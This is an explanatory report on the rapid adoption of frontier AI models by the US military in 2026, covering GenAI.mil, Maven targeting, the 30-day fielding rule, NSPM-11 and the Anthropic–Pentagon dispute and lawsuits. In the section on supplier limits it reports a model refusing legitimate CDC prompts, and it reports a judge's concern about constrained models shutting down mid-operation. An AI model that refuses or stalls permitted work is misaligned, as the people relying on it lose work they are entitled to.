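# Rapid military adoption of frontier AI models, and whether such models can be controlled or shared like weapons

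## What frontier models are and how armed forces came to use them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Private companies build these models, mostly for civilian customers who want help with writing, programming and research. Armed forces want the same help, and since 2024 the US military in particular has brought frontier models onto its networks, including classified networks. In 2026 the US government ordered its forces to adopt new models within weeks of their public release, and for part of June it barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from using two American models. The disputes over these decisions concern who decides how a military uses a model, who may have the model, and how much testing comes first.

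Most of the models in this report are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. An agent is a model of this kind that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision.

"Frontier" describes a model's rank relative to others, so the models that qualify change every few months. Legislators need a more stable definition. Under a California statute of September 2025, a frontier model is one that its developer designed for general output, that adapts to a wide range of tasks, and that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A state agency must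 review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

At the end of 2026, three American companies make the strongest publicly available models: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). A fourth American developer, xAI, makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download.

### Who holds the weights

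Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Much of what a supplier and a government can do to each other therefore depends on where the copies are.

With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the company or its cloud partner, and users reach the model over a network. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) gets Gemini this way. Google Cloud (2025) offers it to three million military and civilian staff from a commercial cloud authorised at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. A host can swap in a better version overnight. Unless the contract forbids it, the host can also alter the model's behaviour, watch for misuse or close an account. A government can restrict third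 parties' access by ordering the company to cut off particular users.

Secret work usually requires a copy of the model on government networks, some of which have no internet connection. Microsoft needed 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in a top-secret government cloud of this kind, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, a defence market analysis. Once a copy is on a disconnected network, the supplier cannot update, correct or withdraw it without the government's cooperation. This arrangement is more secure but slower to set up, and the government still depends on the supplier. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, admitted in 2026 that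 the department had relied on a single AI vendor for classified work and could not easily start using another.

The White House has since tried to settle the matter with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the software reseller Carahsoft's summary in *Guidance National Security Presidential Memo NSPM 11*, the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval.

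An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Neither its maker nor the maker's government can recall it. An army and its enemies can both run such a model on their own machines without asking permission.

These arrangements also determine which safeguards remain in place. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain uses. A refusal that the developer trained into the model is copied along with the weights, although someone who holds the weights can often train it out. Filters and monitoring run alongside the model on its servers, so they protect against misuse only as far as the operator of those servers wants.

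### What armed forces use the models for

Frontier models are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, and often the same ability serves both. A model that can summarise a company's contracts can also summarise intelligence reports. Most of the military uses that officials describe in public are also common in large offices.

The main channel for office work is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon web portal that opened in December 2025. In his launch memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered it for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). By June 2026, officials were boasting that they used it to generate reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The portal began with only Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at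 the end of August 2026, according to its own news service (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

Officials have given different figures for how many people use the GenAI.mil portal. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used it and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. By his account, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported those numbers. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's higher count. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so at least one figure is out of date or counts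 something else. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried the portal. These figures do not measure how much the work has improved.

AI-assisted programming has spread far enough that the Pentagon has written rules for it. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026 and sets procedures for programming with AI help (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Staff without programming jobs also build software tools, and by April they had made 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil.

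The Maven Smart System is the central system for intelligence analysis. It is a software platform from the data company Palantir that puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other sources on one map. The US combatant commands and NATO allies use it. Maven relied on AI long before it had a language model. Specialised computer-vision models find and label objects in images, and analysts check the labels. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer cited by CSIS, says a language model can then take in thousands of these detections and look for patterns over time. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that officials have since begun extending the platform to logistics, force readiness and budgets.

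The dual-use problem is sharpest in cyber operations. The most capable models can find unknown flaws in software, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with very little human input, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026). Both defenders patching a network and attackers breaking into it need to find such flaws. For this reason, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access for defensive work. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" and said the government had to harden its networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026).

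The most striking claim of time saved comes from planning. An anonymous Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used generative AI to write corps and division operations orders for the Latin American theatre in about six weeks, a job that normally takes nine to twelve months. The claim rests on that official's account alone, which includes no measure of the orders' quality.

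In targeting support, Maven draws a yellow box around a possible target in live video. When the user selects the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons within reach. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the attack in the same program. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and gave their precise locations, according to Washington Post reporting that the Examiner cites.

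The frontier model's contribution to Maven's speed is uncertain. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the military's satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published measurement supports either number. The evidence for the older technology is firmer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq war's best targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of that work came before Claude reached classified networks.

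### Advising on a strike and carrying one out

In all of these uses, a person acts on what the model produces. By contrast, an autonomous weapon system, as defined in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), can "select and engage targets" without further input from a human operator once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and point out possible targets, rank those already chosen and time the shot, provided the operator still decides what to hit.

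The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the test concerns the human's role and has little to do with how advanced the technology is. The same language model could therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on what it connects to and what its users authorise it to do. Maven, as CSIS describes it, is on the advisory side because the user picks the target and orders the strike. Hegseth testified to the Senate in April 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. The department's formal view, according to a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use.

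Two lines of criticism challenge that distinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that an adviser can have a great deal of power. They point out that AI systems already filter which data count and which options reach a commander, so commanders are judging material that software has already sorted. The directive's glossary gives this argument some support. It defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, and a system that gives an officer a list of targets with coordinates has done much of that identification.

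Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, arguing that the directive's test is functional and so should cover any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator, whether or not it sits inside a drone or missile. They expect such software soon but do not claim that Maven is already an example. For the systems in use in 2026, then, human approval keeps the model an adviser under US policy. The definition does not determine whether the person approving has the time and information to disagree, which is a question of fact.

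### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's turn to commercial AI began in 2017 with Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System later grew. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against military work, and Palantir took its place. The department published an AI strategy in February 2019 (*DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2019). In February 2020 it adopted ethical principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and in June 2022 it added a strategy for putting responsible AI into practice. All three documents predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

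For some time afterwards the department made do with what Mazol called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Commercial models arrived piecemeal. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks, and Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to deploy its models there. Some headquarters staff used other models through an Army workspace running on software from the company Ask Sage.

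On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) greatly broadened the arrangement by awarding contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for a range of missions (CDAO, 2025). Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government may spend under it, so the companies had no guarantee of receiving the combined $800 million.

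The awards followed a pattern in which the armed forces follow the commercial market for frontier models. Forecast International contrasts this with the history of GPS and drones, which grew largely out of military research. Cameron Stanley, who now heads the CDAO, has described the approach as paying for a licence instead of owning the software, with the department adapting commercial models to its own data. This gives the military a product it could not easily build itself, but the companies that supply it have many other customers and their own policies on what their models may do.

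The Department of War opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 and promised that more models would follow Gemini on the platform, for use by civilians, contractors and troops (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy memo that made quick delivery of new models a condition of buying them (Department of War, 2026).

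## How the Pentagon fields a new model within 30 days

The 30-day rule takes up one paragraph of Hegseth's six-page memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War published without its classified annex. Hegseth writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old". He directs the CDAO, the department's AI office, to arrange with suppliers a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion" when buying models in future.

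Hegseth requires the CDAO to make 30-day delivery possible, but he does not require the department to field every new model by the thirtieth day, and he sets no penalty for lateness. He makes speed a primary criterion, equal in rank to benchmarks for model "objectivity" that the CDAO had 90 days to write, but he does not tell buyers how to weigh the two. The speed criterion applies only to future acquisitions, so it did not govern the July 2025 contracts. The memo also does not define "deployed". The word might cover a trial version on one unclassified network, or it might mean every network the forces use, since Hegseth adds that updates must reach "all echelons".

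### Seven projects and their monthly reports

Most of the memo concerns seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which Hegseth wants the rest of the department to copy. GenAI.mil is one of them.

| Area | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Competitions that pair combat units with technologists to test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
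| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Frontier models for all three million personnel, at every classification level |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building and deploying agents in office work |

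Each project has one leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Under Secretary Emil Michael. The first demonstration by intended users was due within six months, by 9 July 2026. Hegseth gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects to follow close behind, and he told the CDAO to rank them by speed and impact.

The monthly reports on the seven projects focus on how quickly each one deploys its product and how long an operational cycle takes. The CDAO separately measures how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and Hegseth wants these measures to be the main basis for deciding which tools to fund and which to retire. Usage is much easier to count than effect on a mission, so a project leader who wants to keep a budget has good reason to seek more users.

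### Data, approvals and the Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth treats the department's own procedures as a main cause of delay, and three of his orders aim to cut through them.

A commercial model doesn't come with information about a unit's spare parts, maintenance records or intelligence reports, so the services had 30 days to give the CDAO their current catalogues of data and of the interfaces for accessing it. The CDAO may order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.

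A system needs a formal security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it may run on a government network. Different parts of the department issue their own approvals, so one office may repeat a review that another has finished. Under reciprocity, the second office accepts the first one's approval. Hegseth tells the CDAO to work with the chief information officer to make reciprocity happen quickly.

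Michael's office runs a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with any remaining obstacles. The board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including the department's own directives and instructions. It cannot waive the new requirements in the defence authorisation act signed on 18 December 2025, which orders the department to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and form a team to assess models. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, explains these requirements in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, and doubts that the board can deliver 30-day fielding because it takes up obstacles one at a time, after they have already caused a delay. Courtney would prefer a standing certification route under which one service accepts another's models by default.

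### The route from a supplier to a soldier's screen

The arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil shows the stages that a model passes through and what can hold it up at each.

The first step is a contract. OpenAI already held one of the four CDAO contracts of July 2025 when it announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February 2026, in its post *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. A disagreement over terms can stop a model at this stage. In December 2025 officials had said that Claude would join GenAI.mil too, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over limits on military use, and Claude was still not on the portal when ChatGPT arrived. In his memo, Hegseth also tells officials to write "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so other suppliers have to agree terms on military use too.

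Security approval took up much of the next half-year. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT on 31 August "after months of security testing". Courtney reports that authorizations to operate routinely take three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. That alone makes a 30-day target impossible unless a new version can rely on existing approvals. Approval is harder still for the Army because its computers range from office clouds to disconnected devices in the field. Approval for the Army's main network does not extend to the field, where each setting needs its own assessment, so soldiers on exercise may get a model long after those at desks.

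The next stage is hosting. OpenAI runs the military version in an authorised government cloud, keeps the data there, and does not use it to train its public models. Karen Dahut, the head of Google's public-sector business, says Google uses software to separate government users inside its commercial cloud, while some competitors use physically separate data centres. In Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Dahut credits this design with quicker security approval. Dahut has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because a supplier with one environment has less to rebuild and recheck when a new version comes out.

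Hosting can also stall for lack of computing power. "We don't have the capacity," the CDAO's Cameron Stanley told a conference in September (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Stanley wants the department to choose models of the right size for each task to reduce running costs. This is in tension with Hegseth's demand for the "latest and greatest" models, since the newest large model is often wasteful for simple tasks such as filling in a travel form.

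Integration makes a model usable at work. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, opened with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Department of War said that other features would follow in sequence. Connecting a model to military software is harder than adding it to a portal, so Hegseth's memo orders programme managers to use modular designs with published interfaces. These let an outside company replace one component without help from the main contractor. If a command system lacks such interfaces, a new model may have security approval but no way to connect to the system.

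The last step is getting people to use it. The Lexington Institute's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* recounts a senior Army official's story that colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their office computers when GenAI.mil first appeared on them. The department offers free training for each model. Officials have given conflicting accounts of the pressure on staff. Gavin Kliger, the chief data officer, told Nextgov that growth had been "organic" and that the department does not prescribe how people use the tools. But Hegseth's launch message, which Lopez quotes, told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their work routine "every single day".

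### The rule against the record

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best test of the 30-day rule, because Google was already on the portal and only had to deliver a new version. Google's commercial customers got the model in February 2026. GenAI.mil users got it in late April, "only eight weeks behind", as Dahut told Nextgov. Eight weeks is 56 days, almost twice the target. But some military users had worked with a preview for several weeks before the April release, and the memo doesn't define deployment. If a preview counts, the delay may have been close to 30 days.

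For ChatGPT and Grok, the clearest interval on record is the time from the announcement of a deal to the day staff could log in. ChatGPT took 203 days. The Lexington Institute dates the Grok deal to 24 December 2025, with integration planned for early 2026. Grok became available 250 days after the deal, on the same day as ChatGPT.

| Model | Start of the interval | On GenAI.mil | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
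| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public release, February 2026 | Late April 2026 | About 56 days |
| ChatGPT Mil | Deal announced, 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 203 days |
| Grok for Government | Deal announced, 24 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 250 days |

The two longer delays measure how long it takes to bring in a new supplier, not how old the models were when staff received them. The Department of War's launch statement for Grok did not name the version, so the time since that version's public release cannot be calculated. When ChatGPT launched at the department, staff got GPT-5.4 Terra, although GPT-5.6 Terra was already OpenAI's latest. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that the newer model would come "soon", and an unnamed Pentagon official told the same outlet that the department was moving at "wartime speed".

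None of the three cases meets the rule on a plain reading. But Gemini took eight weeks, well under the three to six months that Courtney says a security approval routinely takes. The department seems able to update a model quickly once its supplier is on the portal, but it is still slow to admit new suppliers. This gives the first supplier an advantage, and Google was the only supplier on the portal for almost nine months.

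### Eight companies on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with companies to put their AI on classified networks. The first announcement included seven: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a young American AI company. Oracle joined the same day or soon after, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Some of these companies develop frontier models and others mainly supply cloud services or chips, because a classified deployment needs both.

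The agreements cover two security grades: Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a "semi-official term", for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic, the first company to reach such networks, was not among the eight companies.

It is less clear what the companies were allowed to do on the day of the agreements. Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' AI was now approved for both grades. According to the official release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the companies agreed to "provide resources to deploy" their products, but the release includes no model names or dates. Later remarks fit the release better than the Breaking Defense report. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that in the summer Stanley was still "looking at" higher classification levels for GenAI.mil. On 22 September,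 at least 114 days after the agreements, Deputy Under Secretary Mazol was still using the future tense when he said "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to the secret network, the top-secret network and special access programmes, which have extra restrictions on who may know of them.

Individual commands may have had some of these models on classified systems earlier, as users of Claude did. But without names and dates, nobody outside the government can check whether the department meets the 30-day rule on the networks where forces plan operations and choose targets. The technical obstacles are also greater there. Microsoft needed 18 months for GPT-4, which suggests how much faster the department has to become.

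### How many people use it, and how much

The portal grew fastest at the beginning. Dahut said it had 500,000 users after a week and one million after a month. By early February, five of the six military branches had made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Officials put the number of users at 1.3 million in April and May, 1.5 million in June and 1.7 million at the end of August.

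These totals count people who have tried the portal, although officials sometimes describe them as regular users. In June, Michael said that one and a half million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, Mazol estimated that there were only half a million near-daily users. Unless two-thirds of the daily users had stopped by then, Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in.

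The number of prompts also suggests light use. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a figure from Michael's office of more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is about 44 prompts per person over five and a half months, or roughly two a week. Heavy users raise the average, so the typical person who had tried the portal sent even fewer.

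The evidence of benefit is mostly examples chosen by the department. Kliger's team told Nextgov about a user at Navy Recruiting Command who built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and about a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency who cut the time needed to draft contract documents "from weeks to hours". Both gains may be real, but they do not show what the other million or more users gained, or whether a one-month-old model serves these people better than a six-month-old one, as the 30-day rule assumes.

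### How the order reaches the services

A secretary's memo changes little until the services rewrite their own plans. By July, two of the three military departments had done so in published AI strategies. The Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, cleared its strategy for publication on 17 April. The strategy commits the department to supporting the Pace-Setting Projects directly and finding its own projects that follow them. It also gives preference to suppliers whose models the department can use for any lawful purpose.

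The Air Force plans to shorten its software update cycles and to develop, test and deploy models through common pipelines that already have security accreditation. If such a pipeline works, a new model can inherit part of its approval from the system around it. This is the most promising answer to the long authorizations that Courtney describes, but the Air Force's strategy covers only the "what" and "why" and leaves the method to an implementation plan that the service had yet to release.

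The Navy's version, *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, came out in July and also covers the Marine Corps. Acting Secretary Hung Cao signed it after more than a year of work, according to the Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Drafting therefore began before Hegseth's memo, and Barry Tanner, who performs the duties of the Navy's chief information officer, said the strategy "formalizes the direction" in which the service was already moving. It centres on a five-step procedure, the "Bits2Effects Cycle", for learning and adapting quickly in competition and war. Staff are to pick the most promising AI projects, evaluate them rapidly and expand those that succeed.

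The Navy also plans to "push risk determinations to the lowest level", so that a local commander or programme office can accept a risk without waiting for headquarters. This should speed up a model's first deployment but could slow later ones. Reciprocity depends on one office trusting another's judgement, which is harder when many small offices apply their own standards. Courtney finds that the services already have this problem, since testers in one service have no duty to accept or even read the findings of testers who certified a model in another.

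### NSPM-11 and the intelligence agencies

Hegseth can give orders only to his own department. On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy to the rest of the national security agencies with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Such a memorandum is a written presidential order to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot override a statute or provide money. NSPM-11 replaces President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes.

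The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to a "national security enterprise" that includes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems or has a national security role. Trump sets out four aims: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance includes testing requirements and the rule against supplier shut-off.

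The adoption section of Trump's order extends Hegseth's policy to the intelligence agencies. They too must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, keep close partnerships with industry, and make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". The order applies more widely than Hegseth's but is less exact, because "without delay" sets no fixed deadline.

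The procurement provisions gave Hegseth, the director of national intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence units 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their buying procedures so that they could bring in the best models quickly and from several suppliers. The stated purpose is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Agencies should look first to commercial or open-source AI, and may customise it or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

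Trump also told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy to start joint exchanges of data and models within the same 120 days. An exchange could save one agency from repeating another's work, if its security officials accept the other agency's approval. A separate plan for access to computing power was due by 3 September. A plan does not itself add computing power, so Stanley's complaint about capacity 19 days after that deadline is unsurprising.

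NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end their contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year, for example for an operational need or for testing, and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The provision gives companies a reason to deliver on the government's terms. It can also work against the memorandum's adoption section, because an agency that drops a supplier loses access to that company's newest models, even if they are the best available.

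## Who sets the limits on military use: the government or the supplier

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was the Pentagon's only supplier of frontier models on its classified networks. By mid-September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of that work to other suppliers, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The dispute led to two lawsuits and conflicting rulings on what the government may do to a supplier that insists on limits.

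### How a supplier can limit use

A supplier's simplest tool is a usage policy, in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain things. The supplier can also build safeguards into the model or run them alongside it, and whoever hosts the model can close the customer's account. If the supplier's engineers work on site with the customer, they learn what the model is for and can object early.

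Most of these tools are weak or missing in classified work. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, describes Claude's safeguards in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the equivalent safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot access a model once it is installed. It therefore has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and no direct way to find out whether the military is following it.

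A model can still refuse requests because of its training, and these refusals can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in court, but Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

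### What "any lawful use" removes

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the military may use a model for anything the law permits, even if the company's usage policy prohibits it. The company can no longer claim a breach of contract over a lawful use it objects to.

Signing the clause does not change the model, so trained-in refusals and any filters stay in place. To remove the refusals, the military has to ask for a differently trained version or retrain the model itself. A supplier could therefore accept the clause and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful work.

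The clause also commits the supplier to any uses that later changes in the law or its official interpretation allow. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A law firm's analysis of NSPM-11 on the legal site Mondaq predicts that the Pentagon will soon do so, possibly radically.

### The two restrictions and the February deadline

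In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its public ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

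Both restrictions had been in the military terms from the start, according to Judge Lin, and the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later remarked that the two threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

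Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others already relying on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As worded, the ban covered even work with no military connection.

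Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days and to add the ban to every defence contractor's contracts.

### Each side's account

The Pentagon's case rests mainly on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic wanted to constrain the military beyond what the law requires and had claimed a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked that operation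 to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. He also accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity, and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

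Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Before the designation, he told officials that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation Michael cited, and Anthropic suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding. The company said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

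Neither account of the "approval role" is quite satisfactory. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and offering an exception loosens a ban, so the offer is hard to see as an attempt to seize control. But having to call a company during an operation is a real problem for a commander, even if the company always says yes.

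### Two laws, two courts, opposite results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both suits on 9 March. One law, section 3252, is a procurement statute that applies to national security systems. The other, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

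| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Suspends Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and sets aside the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |

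The March injunction covered Hegseth's order to contractors and the removal memo, which Lin counted as part of the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay.

In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the interests differently, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the remaining designation still kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. From April, contractors could therefore buy Claude for their civilian business but not for their Pentagon work.

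In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in section 3252, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. It counted against Michael that on 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, he had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors.

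The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny, they read that law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. They wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so a bad motive is not required. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

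Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive subversion because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

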